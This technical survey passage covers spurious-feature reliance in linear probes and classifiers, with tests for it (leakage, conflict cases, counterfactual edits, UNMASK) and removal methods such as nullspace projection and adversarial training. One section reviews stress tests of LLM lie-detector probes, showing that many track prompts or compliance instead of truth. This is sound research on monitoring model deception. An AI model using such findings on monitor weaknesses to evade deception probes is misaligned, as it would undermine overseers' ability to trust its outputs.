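If δ_A has length 3 and δ_B has length 1, the score is 4, and the probe follows A. The score depends only on the lengths because the terms for the overlap between the two directions cancel. Reversing the correlation in the training data gives the same expression, which fits the finding that reversing it rarely changed which feature a probe followed.

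This is a simple case of the variance preference. In balanced data, a feature that shifts the activations by δ adds a variance of ‖δ‖²/4 along its direction, so the feature with the larger shift adds more variance. Whitening can't identify the intended feature here because the two features always change together in the training data.

### Naming the intended feature

The researchers also told the model which feature to use, for example by prompting it to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this made the classifier rely more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the other feature had been stronger. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even for lying. The classifier relied less on a few features that were already very strong when the prompt named them.

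The instruction barely affected the probes, even though it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. The instruction changed the model's answer but hardly changed the activations for the passage, which are the probes' only input. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole path from the prompt to the answer, so the model can learn to use the instruction when it answers. Consistent with this, the activations at the last token before the answer predicted the fine-tuning strengths better than the passage averages did (rank correlation 0.85 against 0.63).

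### Findings that fit the margin, the variance or neither

The margin argument explains why a classifier gives weight to a feature it doesn't need, even when both features have equal variance. It also fits the finding that the number of counterexamples affected the classifiers, but their share of the data did not. Counterexamples here are training texts that have only one of the two features and are labelled by the weaker one. A max-margin classifier depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, so adding more ordinary examples far from it doesn't change the classifier.

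The variance argument better predicts which feature a probe will rely on. It also explains why blatant lies and explicit instructions have so little effect on probes, because neither changes the averaged activations much.

Both arguments seem necessary to explain one result. The researchers added a third combination to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and held out only the fourth. In an idealised case with two noise-free coordinates, a max-margin classifier would always classify the fourth combination correctly, however small the weaker feature was. The actual classifiers did so for 69% of pairs and consistently failed when the strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats. This is probably because real training penalises large weights, and a very small feature has no effect without them.

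Neither argument explains much about fine-tuning, because both assume fixed activations, and fine-tuning changes them. A single planted string barely changes the average activations of a passage, yet fine-tuned models relied on such strings much more than probes did, perhaps because attention can pick out one token. The orientation of the correlation also affected which feature a fine-tuned model learned. A model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned the mood, but it learned the confidence when the moods were swapped. The researchers couldn't find a reason for this. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that used neither and gave almost every text the same label.

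The variance argument also does not explain why lying changes the activations so little. Lying was among the weakest features at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, so probing a different layer would not have solved the problem.

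## Detecting reliance on the nuisance feature

Accuracy can't reveal whether a score mixes in the nuisance, as Klein's scores T and T + 0.5N illustrated. These are their values when the task label T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1:

| | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, N = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| T = 1, N = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 0, N = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T = 0, N = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. Only the second score moves when N alone changes, and it moves by half the distance between the two classes.

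If the scores are noisy, the mixed score can look better than the pure one. Suppose that both scores vary around the values in the table with a standard deviation of 0.5, that the classes are balanced and that κ is 0.9. The pure score then has an AUROC of 0.92 and the mixed score 0.97, because N usually pushes it in the right direction. At κ = 0.5, the mixed score's AUROC falls to 0.90, while the pure score's stays at 0.92. Choosing the more accurate score on data like the training set would therefore wrongly select the mixed score, which relies on the nuisance feature.

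A probe's accuracy is not a reliable sign that the activations contain the nuisance feature. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on MultiNLI pairs without negation words, then trained probes for negation on its activations. When negation and the task label were uncorrelated in the probe's data (κ = 0.5), the probe was right about half the time, so it didn't detect negation. As κ increased, so did the probe's accuracy, because the probe could use the task feature instead.

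### A clean classifier as the benchmark

Low accuracy on the minority groups suggests that a classifier relies on the nuisance, but those examples may also be hard for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare the classifier with a clean one, which doesn't use the nuisance, on the same examples. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = | 1 − (minority accuracy of the classifier) / (minority accuracy of the clean classifier) |

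If the classifier gets 60% of the minority examples right and the clean classifier gets 80%, the score is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the two are equally accurate on these examples.

The clean classifier learns only from examples that all have the same nuisance value, so the nuisance can't help predict the label. For MultiNLI, these are the pairs without negation words. For a dataset of tweets in which the nuisance is the author's gender, they are the tweets by women.

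The spuriousness score was tested on artificial sentences of ten words, where the task was to detect number words and the nuisance feature was sentence length. Adding or deleting ten copies of the word "pad" changes only the length, so the effect of length on the predicted probability could be measured directly. The correlation between this effect and the score was 0.83 with 10% label noise and 0.95 with 30%. These results are encouraging, although the p-values imply only about six data points for each correlation.

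The score has two weaknesses. First, because it uses an absolute value, a classifier that beats the clean one on minority examples also gets a positive score. If their accuracies are 90% and 80%, for example, the score is 0.125, although nothing suggests that the better classifier relies on the nuisance feature. Second, the clean classifier may be a poor benchmark when the task needs the feature. A classifier trained only on pairs without negation words has had no labelled examples of how "not" changes the meaning, so it may do badly on minority pairs that contain it. If the benchmark is low, the score understates how much another classifier relies on negation.

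### Leakage, conflict cases and edits

Klein uses three tests that don't need a clean classifier. The first, leakage, measures whether the score still predicts the nuisance among texts with the same task label:

leakage = average over both task labels of | AUROC of the score for N − 0.5 |

The second test is the task AUROC on conflict cases, the texts where T and N differ. These are the minority groups again, but AUROC measures how the score ranks them rather than how many fall on the right side of a threshold.

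The third test changes only the nuisance in each text and measures how far the score moves:

nuisance sensitivity = (average change in score when only N changes) / (average score gap between the task classes)

The change counts as positive if it matches the direction of the training correlation. A sensitivity of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the task label would. The gap in the denominator comes from data with κ = 0.5, so the nuisance doesn't inflate it.

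Without noise, the two scores from the start of the section give these results:

| Test | What it needs | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary test data | Task labels | 1 | 1 |
| Leakage | Task and nuisance labels | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC on conflict cases | Task and nuisance labels | 1 | 1 |
| Nuisance sensitivity | Edited texts | 0 | 0.5 |

Leakage detects the mixture but doesn't measure its size. The score T + 0.001N has the same leakage as T + 0.5N, because the AUROC depends only on the ranking. The conflict test misses the mixture here, since T + 0.5N still ranks the conflict cases correctly. With the noise assumed earlier, the test would detect it, giving 0.92 for the pure score and 0.76 for the mixed one. Klein warns that a high value on this test doesn't prove a score is valid, because −N also ranks all the conflict cases correctly, even though it doesn't include T.

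Edits measure the effect directly, but any rewriting can shift a score slightly. Klein therefore compares them with placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the task label nor the nuisance feature. Positive shifts in some texts can also cancel negative shifts in others, so the average absolute change is worth reporting too.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

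Klein applied these tests in four settings. One uses CEBaB, with service as the task and food as the nuisance, and another uses the surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios, with gender as the nuisance. In the other two, the task is to detect negative reviews in the same collection of short Amazon reviews. The nuisance is negation in one and first-person words such as "I" and "my" in the other. Negation words occur in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, whereas first-person words are about equally common in both.

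In each setting, Klein resampled the training data to a κ of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and fitted 70 linear probes to each language model's activations. The probes differed in the layer, the fitting method and the settings of that method. At κ = 0.9, the best probe's AUROC was between 0.966 and 0.998, and many others were statistically equivalent to it, with a difference of less than 0.01. The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivities among these equivalent probes:

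| Task and nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review, negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review, first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting only what a CEBaB review says about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class for the most sensitive of the equivalent Qwen probes. In Bias in Bios, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best one, but some of these reacted more than four times as strongly to the subject's gender as others. Placebo edits typically moved the scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap between the classes, so the act of editing explains little of these effects. It could explain part of the result for negation, where the sensitivities are small.

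The two Amazon settings show that the correlation in the probe's own training data is enough to cause reliance. First-person words don't predict sentiment in ordinary reviews, but at κ = 0.9 the typical probe's sensitivity to them was 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of this difference arises because negation edits moved the scores slightly in the opposite direction when T and N were uncorrelated in training. Relative to that baseline, the correlation raised sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

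Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the systematic effect. At κ = 0.5, the near-best probes had sensitivities between −0.08 and 0.08 in Bias in Bios and both Amazon settings, but some near-best Qwen probes on CEBaB still had sensitivities up to 0.28. Changes on individual reviews were also larger than the average suggests, with a typical absolute change of 0.25 of the gap and a typical signed change of only 0.07.

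The overlap between the directions for food and service explains part of what remains. Take a probe whose weights are δ_T, the difference between the average activations of the two service classes. If changing the food rating moves the activations by δ_N, then

nuisance sensitivity = (δ_N · δ_T) / ‖δ_T‖² = cosine × ‖δ_N‖ / ‖δ_T‖

With a cosine of 0.7 and two changes of equal length, the sensitivity is 0.7, even though the training data has no correlation. Klein found that the overlap in the activations predicted the measured sensitivity of such probes with an average error of 0.11. Probes fitted by logistic regression were affected much less, since their weights can separate the service classes without following δ_T exactly.

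In a simulation, increasing the overlap from none to nearly complete raised the sensitivity of ordinary probes by more than 0.8 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03, so the AUROC alone would hardly have revealed the increase in sensitivity.

### Choosing a less sensitive probe

A probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how sensitive it was to the nuisance feature. At κ = 0.9, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting. Checking that a probe responds to the task feature doesn't reveal nuisance reliance either. On CEBaB, every near-best probe's score shifted by about a full class gap when the service description changed, regardless of how much it shifted when the food description changed.

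Klein then tried choosing probes by their AUROC on conflict cases from a development set, which requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. Klein also tried adding probes trained with the nuisance erased to the candidates. To erase it, Klein computed the average difference in activations between texts with and without the nuisance within each task class, then removed these directions from the activations before training the probes. Erasure therefore also requires nuisance labels for the training data.

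The table shows the sensitivity of the chosen probe at κ = 0.9, averaged over three training samples:

| Task and nuisance | Model | Highest AUROC | Best on conflict cases | Best on conflict cases, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
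| Negative review, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Negative review, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

When erased probes were available, the conflict test always chose one, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.007 on average. When it chose among ordinary probes, the AUROC fell by at most 0.012. These losses are small, so the conflict test seems worth running whenever nuisance labels exist. It cannot detect −N, but that matters little here because all the candidates predict the task well. Choosing the probe with the least leakage worked less reliably and raised the sensitivity to negation from 0.04 to 0.07 for Qwen.

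The result for food and service is still not good. Even the best choice for Qwen moves a third of the way to the other service class when only the food changes.

### The quality of machine-made edits

People wrote the CEBaB edits, and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the others. For Bias in Bios it swapped names, pronouns and gendered nouns. For the Amazon reviews it proposed short replacements, such as "fails" for "doesn't work". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which was edited, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. Both accepted 93% of the gender edits, 58% of the negation edits, 68% of the first-person edits and 41% of the human-written food edits.

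Klein tested the judges by planting errors in edits they had already accepted. At most 10% of edits with a reversed opinion got past both judges, and none with a changed occupation did. But up to 18% of edits that made the opinion stronger or weaker passed, and so did more than half of those with a small factual change. On CEBaB, which has human labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, up from 83% before filtering. The judges also rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted ones may not be typical.

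Negation is again the difficult case, because removing a negation word can easily change how strong an opinion is. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% and 22% of them as wrong. Most of these errors came from adding a negation, such as changing "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary". Replacing "not good" with "bad" makes a review more negative, which a probe for negative sentiment should detect. This is probably why removing negation words moved the scores slightly towards "negative" even for probes trained on uncorrelated data. A sensitivity of a few hundredths for negation is therefore indistinguishable from a correct response to imperfect edits.

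The ranking of the probes hardly depended on which edits Klein kept, but the size of the effect sometimes did. For near-best CEBaB probes, sensitivity ranged from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and from 0.41 to 1.15 on all edits. So the comparisons between probes are more trustworthy than the exact values.

Editing does not work well for every nuisance feature. Klein also tested toxicity probes on online comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. Swapping the group often changes what a comment claims, as in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, and the judges rejected most of the swaps. The conflict test needs no edits. It showed that, at κ = 0.9, the most accurate probes more often than not ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

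### Finding nuisances that nobody has named

All these tests require someone to specify the nuisance feature first. UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for candidate features automatically and then checks whether a classifier uses them.

GPT-4o reads training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for a given text. This makes the pattern precise and lets it be checked on the whole dataset without using GPT-4o again. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI pairs. Removing duplicates and patterns whose code didn't match its description left 172.

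UNMASK then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. It divides the data in two, tests every pattern on the larger part, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the smaller part. A pattern passes only if the association is significant both times and the odds ratio is at least 1.5. UNMASK also drops patterns that are present in nearly all examples of a label or that predict it poorly, merges patterns that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision.

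UNMASK then looks at the examples that contain a pattern but don't have its usual label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should predict the usual label too often on these examples. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns, but something else in those sentences could still explain the excess.

For the final test, GPT-4o rewrites the examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the new pair without access to the intended answer. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

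Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. These are some of them:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
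| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The system thus rediscovered word overlap and negation without any hints. (The exact odds ratio for negation, 2.86, applies to a list of 21 negation words, although the paper's introduction gives it for "never" alone.)

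The last row shows the strong pattern that neither model seemed to use, but the evidence for that is weak. The average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as for the confirmed negation patterns, but it failed the test because only 27 examples were available. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a sample of that size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. The row above is a better example of a strong association without reliance, because RoBERTa's average change there was close to zero across 78 examples.

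The confirmed effects may also be overestimated. GPT-4o removes all of the patterns in a text together, so each pattern gets credit for the combined effect. The test also compares the drop with zero instead of with the drop after a placebo edit. A human reviewer found that 5 of 50 accepted MultiNLI edits had arguably changed the label, for example by turning "never" into "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, a classifier that correctly responds to the change will lose up to ten points on average, more than the whole effect for negation. The reviewer considered all five borderline, so the true distortion is probably much smaller.

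A test on film reviews shows that rewriting alone doesn't always produce a positive result. UNMASK found patterns in the reviews such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent", with odds ratios of about 5. When GPT-4o removed these words and kept the sentiment, BERT's predictions moved by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed.

UNMASK's patterns can also help reduce the reliance. The same lines of code sort the training data into groups by label and pattern. Existing debiasing methods can then use these groups, so nobody has to annotate the nuisance by hand. For BERT on MultiNLI, the most successful method combined a product of experts with extra weight for the rare groups. It raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by no more than 1.2 points. For toxic online comments, retraining only the last layer on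 balanced groups worked best, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. UNMASK's patterns for the toxic comments covered six of the eight annotated identity groups but missed "male" and "female".

The main limitation is that a line of code must be able to check the text for each nuisance feature, which usually rules out features such as a writer's style or a review's topic.

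### Lie detection

Lie detectors for language models are probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is false. If the model was trained to be honest, it usually also assigns true answers a higher probability than false ones, and true answers comply with what its developers want. A probe could learn either of these nuisance features instead of truth.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a character and once as the normal assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant consistently says. A role-played falsehood is not clearly deception,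 but they argue that it can do users the same harm.

The prompt is an obvious nuisance feature in this form of the data, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the character prompt, so the prompt no longer indicates which answer is true. This version also reverses two other correlations, because the true answer now breaks character and is the one the model would be less likely to give.

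They also built three smaller test sets, each of which sets truth against one other property:

- **Likelihood:** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, the false answer is by far the more probable one.
- **Character belief:** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The model is free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets, and a wrong sum appears in square ones.

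Every example in these sets is a conflict case, so a probe that follows the other property instead of truth will score close to 0, below the chance level of 0.5.

The researchers tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to conversations. The table gives the AUROC for some of them on Llama 3.3 70B, along with the researchers' own probe:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Character belief | Compliance |
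|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a conversation | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
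| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the shared character prompt, three of the earlier probes fell below chance, including two that had performed well with separate prompts. The performance of the probe trained on answers to the same prompt barely changed, which makes sense because it could not have learned to rely on the prompt from its training data.

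The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. All but one scored below chance, and several scored close to 0, so they rated the wrong sum in the right brackets as the more truthful answer. The exception, which contrasts "yes" and "no" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.96. But it scored only 0.20 with separate prompts, so it was probably tracking non-compliance rather than truth, which makes it a real example of the −N score that can pass a conflict test. Results were more mixed in the two Gemma models, where some of the earlier probes did well on compliance.

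The shared prompt also forces the model to process an answer it wouldn't have written there, and this alone might make a probe perform worse. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt, so that the false answer was the unnatural one. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.33 to 0.99, and six other probes also improved. The probes' performance therefore depends on the direction of the correlations, not on whether the text is unnatural.

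The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression on the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn. Its training data consists of simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, split equally among three formats. The first two are plain and negated statements, such as that a city is or is not in Russia. In the third, the prompt tells the model to always give one answer, such as "No", and then asks a question such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" answers, labeled by whether they are correct, so the true answer goes against the instruction. The models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the false answer that followed the instruction, so the true answer in this format is also the unlikely one.

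The third format seems to cause most of the improvement. Without it, a probe trained on the same kinds of statements scored 0.11 on compliance and 0.89 under the shared prompt. Adding it raised these scores to 1.00 and 0.98, even when the researchers left out the additional facts about elements. The probe achieved this improvement although only a third of its training examples break the correlation.

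The perfect scores on the three special tests are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed the training data to break the same correlations. The shared character prompt is a fairer test, and on it the new probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.99 on Gemma 4 31B. It did worse on some fictional characters, with an AUROC of only 0.69 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

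A probe that passes tests for known nuisances may still rely on another one. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.00 with separate prompts and at least 0.99 on likelihood, character belief and compliance. But it scored 0.17 under the shared character prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified which property it tracks there.

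## Removal guided by a trained probe

A probe that detects an irrelevant feature also identifies a direction in the activations, and deleting that direction is one way to remove the feature. Another is to train the encoder until the probe can no longer detect the feature. Researchers developed both methods largely to keep classifiers from basing decisions on attributes such as gender and race. Both methods are limited by how well the probe isolates the irrelevant feature, and a probe trained on data where that feature correlates with the task feature often uses both.

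### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It needs the activations from a trained encoder and a nuisance label for each text. The procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the nuisance from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation vector the part that lies along the probe's weights.
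3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.

For a nuisance with two values, the second step is

z′ = z − (ŵ · z) ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. After this step ŵ · z′ is zero for every text, so the probe can no longer distinguish any of them. The vectors for which a probe's score is zero form its nullspace, which gives the method its name. Of all the points in the nullspace, the projection picks the one closest to the original vector, so it changes the activations as little as possible for that probe.

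One projection is rarely enough, because other directions usually predict the nuisance too. The method therefore repeats the projection with a newly trained probe, removing one more dimension each round. The goal is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier predicts the nuisance better than a constant guess. Ravfogel and colleagues reason that a text classifier's last layer, which is also linear, can't use a linearly guarded nuisance. So they freeze the encoder, project its activations and retrain only the last layer.

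The first test of the method used word vectors for thousands of words that lean male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before the projections and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds, so the method protects only against linear classifiers.

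### Training the encoder against a probe

Adversarial removal happens while the encoder is still learning. A probe, here called the adversary, learns to predict the nuisance from the activations, while the encoder learns to do the main task and to make the adversary fail:

encoder's loss = main-task loss − λ × adversary's loss

In practice, a gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the activations on unchanged but multiplies the gradient that flows back to the encoder by −λ. The same update therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder in a way that makes the adversary less accurate.

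Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. The main task was to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and the nuisance was the author's race, gender or age. (The race labels are really predictions from location and dialect.) During training the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance, so the removal seemed to have worked. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture as the adversary:

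| Main task, nuisance | Fresh probe after ordinary training | Fresh probe after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but very little for gender and age. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh probe for race scored even higher, at 59.7% instead of 56.0%.

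Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once reduced the fresh probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder couldn't learn the main task at all. *BLIND* (2022), which introduced a later debiasing method, also tested adversarial training and found it too unstable to be practical.

It isn't clear why a fresh probe succeeds where an identical adversary fails. One plausible reason is that the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. If the encoder reverses the sign of the direction that encodes race, the adversary is wrong until it adapts, but a fresh probe learns the new sign. Elazar and Goldberg suggest another reason, that rare words typical of one group get too few updates during training to lose their association with it. In support of this, the tweets that fresh probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than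 the tweets on which the probes disagreed.

The two labels were balanced in this data, so the fresh probe couldn't predict race from sentiment. In another experiment, Elazar and Goldberg trained the encoder on tweets in which race and sentiment were correlated, but they still trained the fresh probe on balanced tweets. The information left after removal is therefore about race and not about a correlated task feature. As Kumar and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the classifiers used it.

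### Projecting the four points

The four-point example shows how projection can go wrong on the first step. In (task, nuisance) coordinates, the texts are at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3), and the max-margin probe for the nuisance has weights (1, 1). Projecting out this direction gives

(task, nuisance) → ( (task − nuisance)/2, (nuisance − task)/2 )

The new first coordinate contains as much of the nuisance as of the task feature. Suppose that the main-task classifier was clean and had weights (1, 0), so that it looked only at the first coordinate. This is what happens to its predictions if nobody retrains it:

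| Text | After projection | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Positive | Undecided |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | Negative | Undecided |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | Negative | Negative |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | Positive | Positive |
| New text (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | Positive | Negative |
| New text (1, −2) | (1.5, −1.5) | Positive | Positive |

The two new texts have the same task feature and differ only in the nuisance feature. The classifier gave them the same label before the projection but gives them opposite labels afterwards, so the attempt to remove the nuisance feature has made a clean classifier depend on it.

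Retraining the last layer wouldn't classify both of the first two texts correctly, because they have opposite task labels and now sit at the same point. The last two training texts still have opposite nuisance labels and lie on opposite sides of the origin, so a second probe would find the only direction left, and projecting it out would move all the texts to (0, 0). If the first probe had found the direction (0, 1), a single projection would have removed the nuisance and left the task coordinate intact.

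### The theorem on projection

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 generalises this example. It keeps the assumptions of their lemma on max-margin probes, so the activations divide cleanly into task entries and nuisance entries, and the probe for the nuisance gives some weight to the task entries. Let s = ŵ · z be the probe's score for a text. The projection changes the two parts of the activations to

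z_task − s ŵ_task  and  z_nuisance − s ŵ_nuisance

If the probe uses both parts, s depends on both features, so each part of the new vector does too. Later projections can't undo this mixing, because the information a projection discards can't be recovered from the remaining vector. The theorem also covers a probe that uses only the task entries, a case Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely. The projection then damages the task feature and leaves the nuisance feature untouched.

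According to the second part of the theorem, each projection shortens the activation vectors as long as the new probe finds a direction that earlier rounds haven't removed and in which the vectors aren't already zero. Enough rounds can therefore erase everything. In the experiments on real text, the vectors got shorter but didn't approach zero. Kumar and colleagues think this is because the activations also contain features that are unrelated to the nuisance and so don't help the probes detect it.

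The theorem guarantees some mixing but doesn't quantify it. The two-coordinate setting is also unusually harsh. Real activations have hundreds of entries and may store the task feature several times, in which case a retrained last layer can recover some of what the projection scrambled.

### Why a probe accuracy of κ is uninformative

A probe for the nuisance can reach an accuracy of κ by predicting the task label, even if the encoder no longer represents the nuisance itself. An encoder that still stores a noisy version of the nuisance can give the same accuracy, so this accuracy doesn't show whether the removal succeeded.

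Insisting on chance accuracy is worse, because it forces the method to damage the task feature. The last layer is itself a linear classifier, so linear guardedness imposes the overall independence condition on its predictions. In the coin example, this condition limited a classifier to 68% accuracy at κ = 0.82. With balanced labels, the general limit is

accuracy on the correlated data ≤ 1.5 − κ

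At κ = 0.9 the accuracy limit is 60%, and a classifier that reaches it gets every minority example right and 44% of the majority examples wrong. At κ = 0.5 the limit is 100%, so guarding the nuisance need not reduce accuracy.

### The theorem on adversarial removal

In Theorem 3.3, on adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues freeze the clean, divided activations and add a trainable linear layer meant to filter out the nuisance. A linear main-task classifier and a linear adversary both take this layer's output as input. The theorem keeps the other assumptions of the lemma's main-task version and adds that the nuisance entries alone must separate the nuisance labels.

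Under these assumptions, there is a filter that lets some of the nuisance through, gives the main task a larger margin than the ideal filter does, and leaves the adversary's accuracy exactly the same. The earlier contradiction example shows why. Its subtle and blatant contradictions are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and its non-contradictions at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Let each filter reduce a text to a single number:

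| Text | Ideal filter: task | Mixed filter: (task + nuisance)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.41 |

Both filters put each of the four texts on the same side of zero. An adversary that predicts the nuisance from the sign is right for two of the four with either filter, so its accuracy gives no reason to prefer the ideal one. The main task favors the mixed filter, whose margin is 1.41 instead of 1. The mixed filter misclassifies only new texts, such as a subtle contradiction without a negation word at (0.5, −1), which it scores at −0.35, on the wrong side of zero.

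Training uses losses rather than accuracies, so the adversary's loss could still steer training away from the mixed filter. The theorem's second part rules this out under two more assumptions. The task and nuisance labels must agree at the main-task classifier's margin points, and the nuisance must help the main task at those points more than it helps the adversary at the adversary's margin points. The combined objective then also favours the mixed filter, and training moves away from the ideal one. These conditions are fairly special. The theorem's first part assumes less and is the more useful warning, because it shows that a classifier can use the nuisance even when the adversary is stuck at a given accuracy.

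### Starting from a clean classifier

Kumar and colleagues then tested both methods without imposing these assumptions. They used MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, and their artificial sentences, with length as the nuisance. They also used two Twitter datasets that follow Elazar and Goldberg's set-up, one for predicting mentions with gender as the nuisance and one for predicting sentiment with race as the nuisance. They encoded the real texts with RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the main task.

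For projection, they began with a clean classifier, which doesn't use the nuisance, so removing the nuisance shouldn't change its predictions. They froze the classifier and applied up to about 20 rounds of projection, with probes trained on data of varying κ. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance for every κ except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%, again except at κ = 0.5. On the artificial sentences, it reached chance at every κ, in fewer rounds when κ was higher.

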